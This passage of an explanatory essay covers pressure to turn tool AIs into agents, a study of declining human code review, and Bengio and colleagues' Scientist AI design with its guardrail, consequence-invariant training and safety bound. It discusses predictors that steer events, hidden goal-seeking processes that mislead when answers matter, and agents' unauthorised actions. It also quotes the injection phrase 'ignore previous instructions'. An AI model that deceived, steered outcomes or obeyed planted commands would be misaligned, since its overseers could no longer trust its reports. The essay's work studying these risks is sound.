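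Armstrong's argument therefore shows that a tool could recommend becoming an agent, but it does not show that the tool would be "motivated", in his word, to make this happen. He himself says that whether the tool would mislead people depends on the preferences its designers gave it. Training could supply this motive. If developers rewarded the planner according to how short the waits became after the owner read its advice, they would select for plans that she would adopt, including plans that gave the program more control.

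Some readers of the essay thought that a tool's passivity would protect people. One argued that a tool told to do a finite task and stop would not create an agent that carried on, because that would disobey the instruction to stop. The reply was that "suggest a plan and stop" limits what the tool does but not what is in the plan. Both are right, so the protection depends on whoever reads the plan. Another reader asked how to stop people from gradually turning a tool into an agent through small changes that each look sensible. The fleet's owner, for example, has a good reason to connect the program to the cars, whether or not the program suggests it.

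### The cost of human review

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that competition will give people many reasons to turn tool AIs into agents. Gwern points out that people using a navigation program want to arrive without driving, and that good directions are only a substitute. The pressure to remove human approval grows as AI gets faster, as in the example of the trading program.

To see how strong this pressure could be, suppose each cycle of work takes 1 minute of computation and 10 minutes of human review. Infinitely fast computation would shorten the cycle from 11 minutes to 10, making the work 1.1 times as fast. Removing the review would shorten it to 1 minute, making the work 11 times as fast. If better hardware had already cut the computation to 6 seconds, removing the review would make the work 101 times as fast.

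A person could also review the work periodically. If they spent 10 minutes checking it after every 20 cycles, the average would be 1.5 minutes a cycle, about 7 times as fast as checking each one. This would save most of the review time while keeping a human reviewer, but the system would have more autonomy because it would act for 20 steps without approval. Coding tools have moved in this direction. Demirer and colleagues distinguish agents that a developer watches and approves in real time from newer ones that work on a task alone and return a finished set of changes.

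The argument about speed gives companies a reason to want autonomy, but not a reason to want standing goals. An agent that works all night on one repair and then stops needs only a goal supplied for that repair. Some jobs, such as keeping a website running, last indefinitely, and for these a company might well want a goal that stays in place from day to day.

#### What happened to code review

Software development is a good test because programmers usually check each other's work. They submit changes as a pull request, which lets others inspect the changes before adding them to the program.

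*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that announced in June 2025 that it wanted to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written. The total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times.

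Over the same period, the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end. The number that people reviewed more than doubled, from about 89 to 211, while the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11 to 99. Human reviews also became less likely to include written comments, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

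This is close to what Gwern's argument predicts. The company kept up mainly by letting work bypass its reviewers, and its target counted merged pull requests regardless of who had read them. He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality, since developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before. But this measure can miss defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and didn't limit spending on commercial coding tools, so the change may be slower elsewhere.

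Results from studies of public code are less consistent. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though maintainers may have read some without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI had no outside review or comment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covered 224 organisations and found that review rates were typically about 8 percentage points lower for AI-written pull requests. This gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may come partly from who uses AI.

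#### More code, but few more releases

Faster coding is worth less if it doesn't lead to more finished software. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to the most autonomous agents, developers' commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the projects they worked on by 50%, and releases by only 30%.

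They explain this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with further work, such as reviewing code or deciding what to release. If the earlier stage's output grows by a factor A while the human work stays fixed, the later stage's output grows by a factor of

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how much the later stage depends on the earlier one, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which makes ρ −3 and means that extra code is a poor replacement for human work. If θ is 0.5, a 1% increase in code would raise the next stage's output by about 0.5%, but a 180% increase would raise it by only 24%. An infinite amount of code would raise it by 26%.

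This supports Gwern's claim that human stages limit the gains from AI, and it shows why companies would want to automate them. MIT Sloan reports that the researchers expect better AI to ease these bottlenecks. But some of the human work is deciding what is worth making, and a company that removed it might just release more software that nobody needed. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally increased but total use of new apps in their first three months had not. They can't tell whether the additional apps were poor or users needed more time to find them. Removing code reviewers would not solve either problem.

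Automated review can also provide a check. The automated reviews at the company that He and colleagues studied could come from a system that only estimates whether a change is faulty, much as Scientist AI could estimate the risk of an agent's next action. The company would still need a way to test whether the estimates were accurate.

Genewein and colleagues accept that a very capable system could in theory lack agency, for example if it answered questions but pursued no goals of its own. But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because human feedback is slow and expensive and there is strong economic pressure to reduce oversight. This is a forecast about what people will choose to build, and the evidence from programming makes it plausible for work where mistakes are easy to reverse. Where mistakes do more harm, there can also be pressure to increase oversight.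 In 2026, for example, AI developers reported unauthorised actions by their agents and paused some of their work.

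## Scientist AI, a design for capability without agency

Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as a design meant to keep goals out of the model. Any goals needed for a task would be in separate code that people can read. In June 2026 Bengio and colleagues published a mathematical argument for its safety, which they revised in July.

### Oracles and services

The idea of a machine that only answers questions is much older. In 2012 Armstrong, Bostrom and their colleague Anders Sandberg examined ways to confine an oracle, the question-answering superintelligence that Armstrong used in his argument for orthogonality. Confinement doesn't stop an oracle from influencing people through its answers, and Yudkowsky had the same worry about Karnofsky's tool.

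In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested replacing the single general-purpose agent with a large collection of AI services. Each service would do a limited job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do most human work without any one system pursuing its own goal across all of it.

Scientist AI is closer to an oracle, since one predictor is meant to answer questions on any subject. But earlier researchers on oracles mostly assumed a finished superintelligence and tried to contain it. Bengio and colleagues want to contain the system while it is being trained, and to train it so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

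### What happens to a false claim

Suppose a manufacturer announces that its electric heater is safe, but the thermostat tends to stick and can start a fire. A language model trained on text learns that people often write "this heater is safe". The more websites copy the announcement, the more likely the model is to repeat it.

Scientist AI would instead record that the announcement was made. In a similar example from Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, the system records that a company said on a certain date that its product was safe, which is true even if the product is dangerous. Software would convert almost everything people write into records like this, with a source and a date. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become a true record that somebody said hello. The software would state as plain fact only direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations.

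The system then treats "the heater is safe" as a hidden variable, a statement that is true or false but that no record settles. A component called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for the records, such as "the thermostat sticks" or "the company tested only new heaters". Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the claim itself among these statements. The Explainer only proposes statements, and the predictor, a neural network, estimates how likely each one is to be true.

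A simple calculation shows how the estimate should work. Suppose the odds that the heater is safe start out even. The manufacturer would announce that it was safe with a probability of 99% if it was and 90% if it wasn't, so the announcement multiplies the odds by only 99/90, or 1.1. A laboratory then finds that the heater fails a test that 1% of safe heaters and 50% of unsafe ones would fail, which multiplies the odds by 0.02. The odds are now

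1 × 1.1 × 0.02 = 0.022,

so the heater has about a 2% chance of being safe. A hundred websites that copied the announcement would hardly change this, because they would have copied it either way.

A user can therefore ask how likely the company is to call its heater safe (close to 100%) and, separately, how likely the heater is to be safe (about 2%). A model that only imitates text cannot reliably distinguish these two questions.

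This depends on the words "the heater is safe" keeping their ordinary meaning inside the network, even though the training data rarely confirm such statements directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that they will, because explaining the laboratory result, the fire reports and the complaints in several languages by one hidden fact is more compact than explaining each record separately. They present this as an assumption and suggest testing it by checking, for example, whether the answers change when someone paraphrases or translates the question.

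#### The guardrail

Before the system releases an answer or lets an agent act, a guardrail checks the likely result. Suppose a school's purchasing agent proposes to order the heaters, and the designers have named a fire that injures someone as a harm to avoid. The predictor estimates a 1% chance of such a fire if the order goes ahead and 0.1% if it doesn't. The guardrail compares the logarithms of the odds:

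log(0.01/0.99) − log(0.001/0.999) ≈ 2.3.

If the designers set the limit at 1, the guardrail blocks the order. The same rule applies to answers. The guardrail would release the 2% estimate, because publishing it would make people less likely to buy the heater, but it might withhold instructions for making the thermostat stick.

The rule is based on the assumption that doing nothing is the safe option, which may not be true when a school has no heating in January. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis.

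The guardrail also relies on the same predictor that produces the answer. If nobody had tested the heater or reported a fire, the predictor might wrongly rate it as safe for lack of evidence, and the guardrail would approve the order. The safety argument addresses predictors whose errors fit together to cause serious harm, so it doesn't cover mistakes of this kind.

### Training without a stake in the outcome

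The predictor's training has a single correct target, the Bayesian posterior. This is the average of the probabilities predicted under all the theories that could explain the data, with more weight on theories that are simple and fit well. Suppose two theories are equally simple and fit equally well. Under one theory, an action has a 20% chance of causing harm, and under the other it has none. The predictor should report 10% instead of picking a theory. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the predictor closer to this target, and so make it safer, though computing power cannot make up for missing data.

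In consequence-invariant training, no part of the process may favour a predictor because of what its answers would cause. This rule covers the score, the method of adjusting the network and the choice between saved versions. For example, developers would break it if they kept whichever version led customers to buy more. Developers may record what happened after people used a predictor and include those records in the training data for a later one, but they may not use those outcomes to score the predictor they are training now.

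A predictor trained like this can still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, and it can model agents. To predict what a con artist will tell a pensioner, it has to infer what he wants and which lie would get it. The con artist chooses the lie because it will bring him money. The predictor answers that he will probably tell that lie, and it gives this answer because the evidence supports it. If pensioners read the prediction and stopped falling for the lie, retraining the predictor on the same records would still produce the same answer. By the causal test, the con artist is therefore an agent with respect to the pensioner's money, and the predictor is not.

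#### Swapping the futures

A predictor can steer events even when its forecasts are accurate, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A counter starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The predictor announces the chance that it will move up, and any figure between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A predictor that favoured 5 could announce 75% whenever the counter was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. The counter would drift to 5 and stay near it, even though every forecast was correct.

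To rule this out, Bengio and colleagues imagine swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand, in this case by exchanging up and down. A predictor is consequence-invariant if the swap doesn't change its answers. Such a predictor must give the same chance of moving up from 3 as of moving down from −3. At zero, it must give up and down the same chance, so it has to announce 50%. The predictor that favours 5 announces 75% at zero, so it is not consequence-invariant.

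The condition would still allow a predictor that always pulled the counter back towards zero, because mirroring that behaviour leaves it unchanged. How much the condition protects in practice depends on how many such symmetries the real world has that the system can also express, which Bengio and colleagues don't analyse. They prove that the ideal Bayesian answers meet the condition, but a partly trained network's answers may not, so they require only that training treat a network and its mirror image alike. They say that even this would be hard to verify by observing the system's behaviour.

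### The safety bound

No real network will match the ideal exactly, so the main theorem covers imperfect ones. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even behind its guardrail, using it would raise the odds of the specified harm by more than the designers accept. The theorem groups predictors by their loss, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal.

Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, among networks whose weights are still random. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share at any level. The theorem is that

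probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

After training, the share of dangerous predictors at each level is at most C × R, so the average over all levels is also at most C × R.

The bound is useful only if both numbers are small enough. Suppose R is one in a billion. If training can multiply the share by 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If it can multiply the share by 100 million, the bound rises to one in ten, which is too high to be a useful safety guarantee.

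#### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be tiny because serious harm requires many errors that fit together. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms its users. For 100 users to come to serious harm, the guardrail might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made any one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be

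0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the number is so small because it treats the errors as independent. Neural networks apply what they learn in one case to similar cases, so a network that failed to recognise slow manipulation would probably miss it in most of the 10,000 replies. If one predictor in 1,000 had that flaw, and the flaw alone was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least about one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a systematic misunderstanding of this kind would be dangerous, but they expect it to be rare because it would conflict with other things the predictor has to get right, such as how a sentence relates to its paraphrases.

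#### Whether training favours them

The argument about C is that training gives no reward for causing harm, so it could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. Training is extremely selective, but mostly for lower loss, and C covers only how it selects among networks that are about equally accurate, such as by tending to find simpler ones. The lack of a reward for harm is a good reason to expect a smaller C than reinforcement learning would produce, but it doesn't give a value for C.

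Bengio and colleagues say that nobody can compute C or R directly in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors with about the same loss. Finding none wouldn't prove the claim, because dangerous predictors might be rare enough for the search to miss but still common enough to be unsafe.

#### Whether small risks add up

The argument also requires the guardrail to be good enough when the predictor is ideal. Approving each answer separately doesn't ensure this. Suppose a harm has a 0.1% chance of happening, and the guardrail blocks any answer that adds more than 0.5 to the logarithm of the odds of that harm. If each answer adds only 0.1, every answer passes. But if the effects simply add up, 50 answers add 5, and the chance of harm rises to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues say that a real system would need some way to divide a total risk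 budget among its answers.

The table shows how much support each part of the argument has.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The probability of a dangerous predictor is at most C × R | Proved from the definitions of C and R |
| Swapping equally likely futures doesn't change the ideal answers | Proved within their mathematical model |
| R is very small | Argued from the number of errors that serious harm requires |
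| C is not very large | Argued from the lack of any reward for causing harm |
| An ideal predictor's guardrail keeps the total risk acceptable | Assumed, and has to be checked for each use |
| Statements about the world keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, with suggestions for testing it |

Someone who doubts the claims about C and R can still accept a weaker result. As computing power increases, the predictor approaches the ideal, and in the limit it becomes as safe as the ideal would be. This doesn't rule out a dangerous predictor before that limit.

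### Predictions that change what they predict

Training on fixed records removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, as it did for the system that forecast elections. But it doesn't always determine which forecast to publish, because more than one could prove correct. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published forecast is 5%, but a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because frightened customers would withdraw their money.

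Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a consistent forecast q as

q = Q(failure | do(publish q)),

where Q is the predictor's estimate. If several values of q meet the condition, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm. For the bank it would publish 5%. This is a choice made for its consequences, so the whole system has some agency, but the goal is in the rule and not in the network. Whoever writes the rule could have a lot of influence over events.

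Sometimes no forecast is consistent. Suppose a road has an 80% chance of a traffic jam if the published forecast is 50% or lower, and a 10% chance if the forecast is higher, because drivers then avoid the road. The scaffold can either publish nothing or publish 50%, which is 30 percentage points too low but closer to the resulting chance than any other forecast would be.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues suggested asking instead what would happen if the system's answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted it unread. The predictor then has no self-fulfilling answers to choose between. But the answer describes a world in which nobody read it, so it may be wrong once people do. The imagined situation must also be consistent with the system's information. If its probability is zero, calculating what would follow means dividing by zero, and no answer is more correct than another. That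 freedom could let a hidden goal influence the answer, so they want the guardrail to reject such questions.

### Goals hidden in the weights

A harder objection is that a goal-seeking process might develop inside the network even though training never rewarded the network for the effects of its answers. Such a process could predict accurately most of the time and give misleading answers when the answers mattered.

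Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to think a hidden agenda is unlikely. First, the system assigns shorter theories a higher starting probability. Each extra bit halves that probability, so adding a hidden agenda that took only 10 bits to describe would make a theory 1,024 times less likely. Second, planning uses computing power that the network needs for its predictions, so the predictions should get worse.

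The first reason holds only if the theory would predict just as well without the agenda. If general goal-seeking machinery were a compact way to solve hard prediction problems, a preference for short descriptions might favour it. The calculation also applies only to the theories the system considers, but the worry is that the network evaluating them might have an agenda.

In a later reply that applies to the network itself, Bengio and colleagues argue that a hidden process could cause serious harm only if it showed up in the system's explanations or produced a pattern of wrong safety estimates. The Explainer puts its reasoning into statements, and the predictor gives each a probability. Training penalises an explanation that sounds plausible but doesn't support its conclusion, because the probabilities will be inconsistent. The safety bound is supposed to make a pattern of wrong estimates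 unlikely, so this part of the reply is only as strong as the case for small values of C and R.

They don't claim to have solved the problem completely, since a network might have beliefs that it can't express as statements. The design also gives the predictor no memory between questions, which makes it harder for a hidden process to carry out a long plan. Developers would train the predictor from scratch, because a network that started as an ordinary language model might already imitate human drives.

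### Experiments and tools

A capable system may need experiments, but something other than the predictor can choose them, as in the search for a drug's threshold dose. Since nobody could list every possible experiment, Bengio and colleagues describe a way to train a separate network that proposes them:

1. The network suggests an experiment, such as running the heater for 12 hours in a cold room.
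2. The system picks a theory at random, with likelier theories coming up more often, for example that the thermostat sticks when it is cold.
3. It simulates a result, assuming that the theory is true.
4. It calculates how much that result would reduce its uncertainty about which theory is right.

After many repetitions, a second network learns to estimate how informative an experiment will be without running all the simulations. The first network then learns to propose informative experiments more often. A guardrail rejects proposals that look dangerous or unethical, and people carry out the others and add the results to the data.

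The network that proposes experiments does have an aim, which is to gain information. One way to do that is to tamper with the source of the information, for instance by making a measuring instrument more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such options from the experiments the network can propose, and would treat the AI's own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

The 2026 design applies similar rules to tools. The scaffold may search a database or run a program if this makes the answer to the current question more accurate. The predictor receives the result as evidence, and new documents go through the same conversion into records of who said what. Any part of the system that learns to choose tools must learn from whether the tools improved the predictions, not from what happened in the world afterwards.

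Under these rules, developers can't train the predictor by letting it act and rewarding it for success. Bengio and colleagues say that such training would bring back the pressure they are trying to exclude, and that their guarantee would no longer apply. Many of today's most capable agents learned partly through such training, and the safety argument doesn't show that a system could match them without it.

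### Using the predictor inside an agent

Anyone with access to a good predictor could turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold that asks it, at each step, what a skilled person would do next, and then carries out the answer. An honest predictor might make such an agent more effective, because its forecasts would be better.

Bengio and colleagues accept this, and propose using another copy of the predictor as a guardrail that checks the questions and answers for likely harm. They add that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks, or the system may find a way round it. But someone who controls the computer can delete the guardrail, so they say that preventing misuse will also take laws and international treaties.

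The design might make an AI harder for outsiders to take over. They sometimes take over an AI agent by hiding a command in a web page, such as "ignore previous instructions". Scientist AI would record that the page contained those words, but it would not have to obey them, just as it would not have to believe a recorded claim that the heater is safe. Bengio and colleagues expect this to help, but they don't claim it would stop an attack on the software that creates the records.

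### What its designers have not built

The 2026 argument describes what Scientist AI must do but leaves much of the method for later. For example, it sets requirements for the software that turns ordinary writing into records of who said what, but gives no finished way to meet them. This is a large gap because the software would have to separate measurements from mere claims across a data set about as large as those used for today's language models.

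The method for weighing theories also needs to work at a larger scale. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues reported that researchers had tried the techniques only on theories in particular fields that were short enough for a small network to generate. Bengio and colleagues argue that the predictor could in principle do everything a text predictor can, since one could ask it for the probability of each possible next word. They haven't tested whether it would perform as well as a text predictor that uses the same amount of computing.

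The 2025 plan includes a more modest interim step of training existing language models to act as guardrails by writing short explanations of what could go wrong and estimating the risk. Such a guardrail would be available sooner, but the argument for training from scratch wouldn't apply to it, because it would start from a model that had learned to imitate people.

Lu and Bengio treat even the full version as one layer of protection among several. In their example, an agent proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the surrounding software compares the estimates with limits people have set. Separate controls restrict which tools and networks the agent can use, and independent monitoring tracks its actions.
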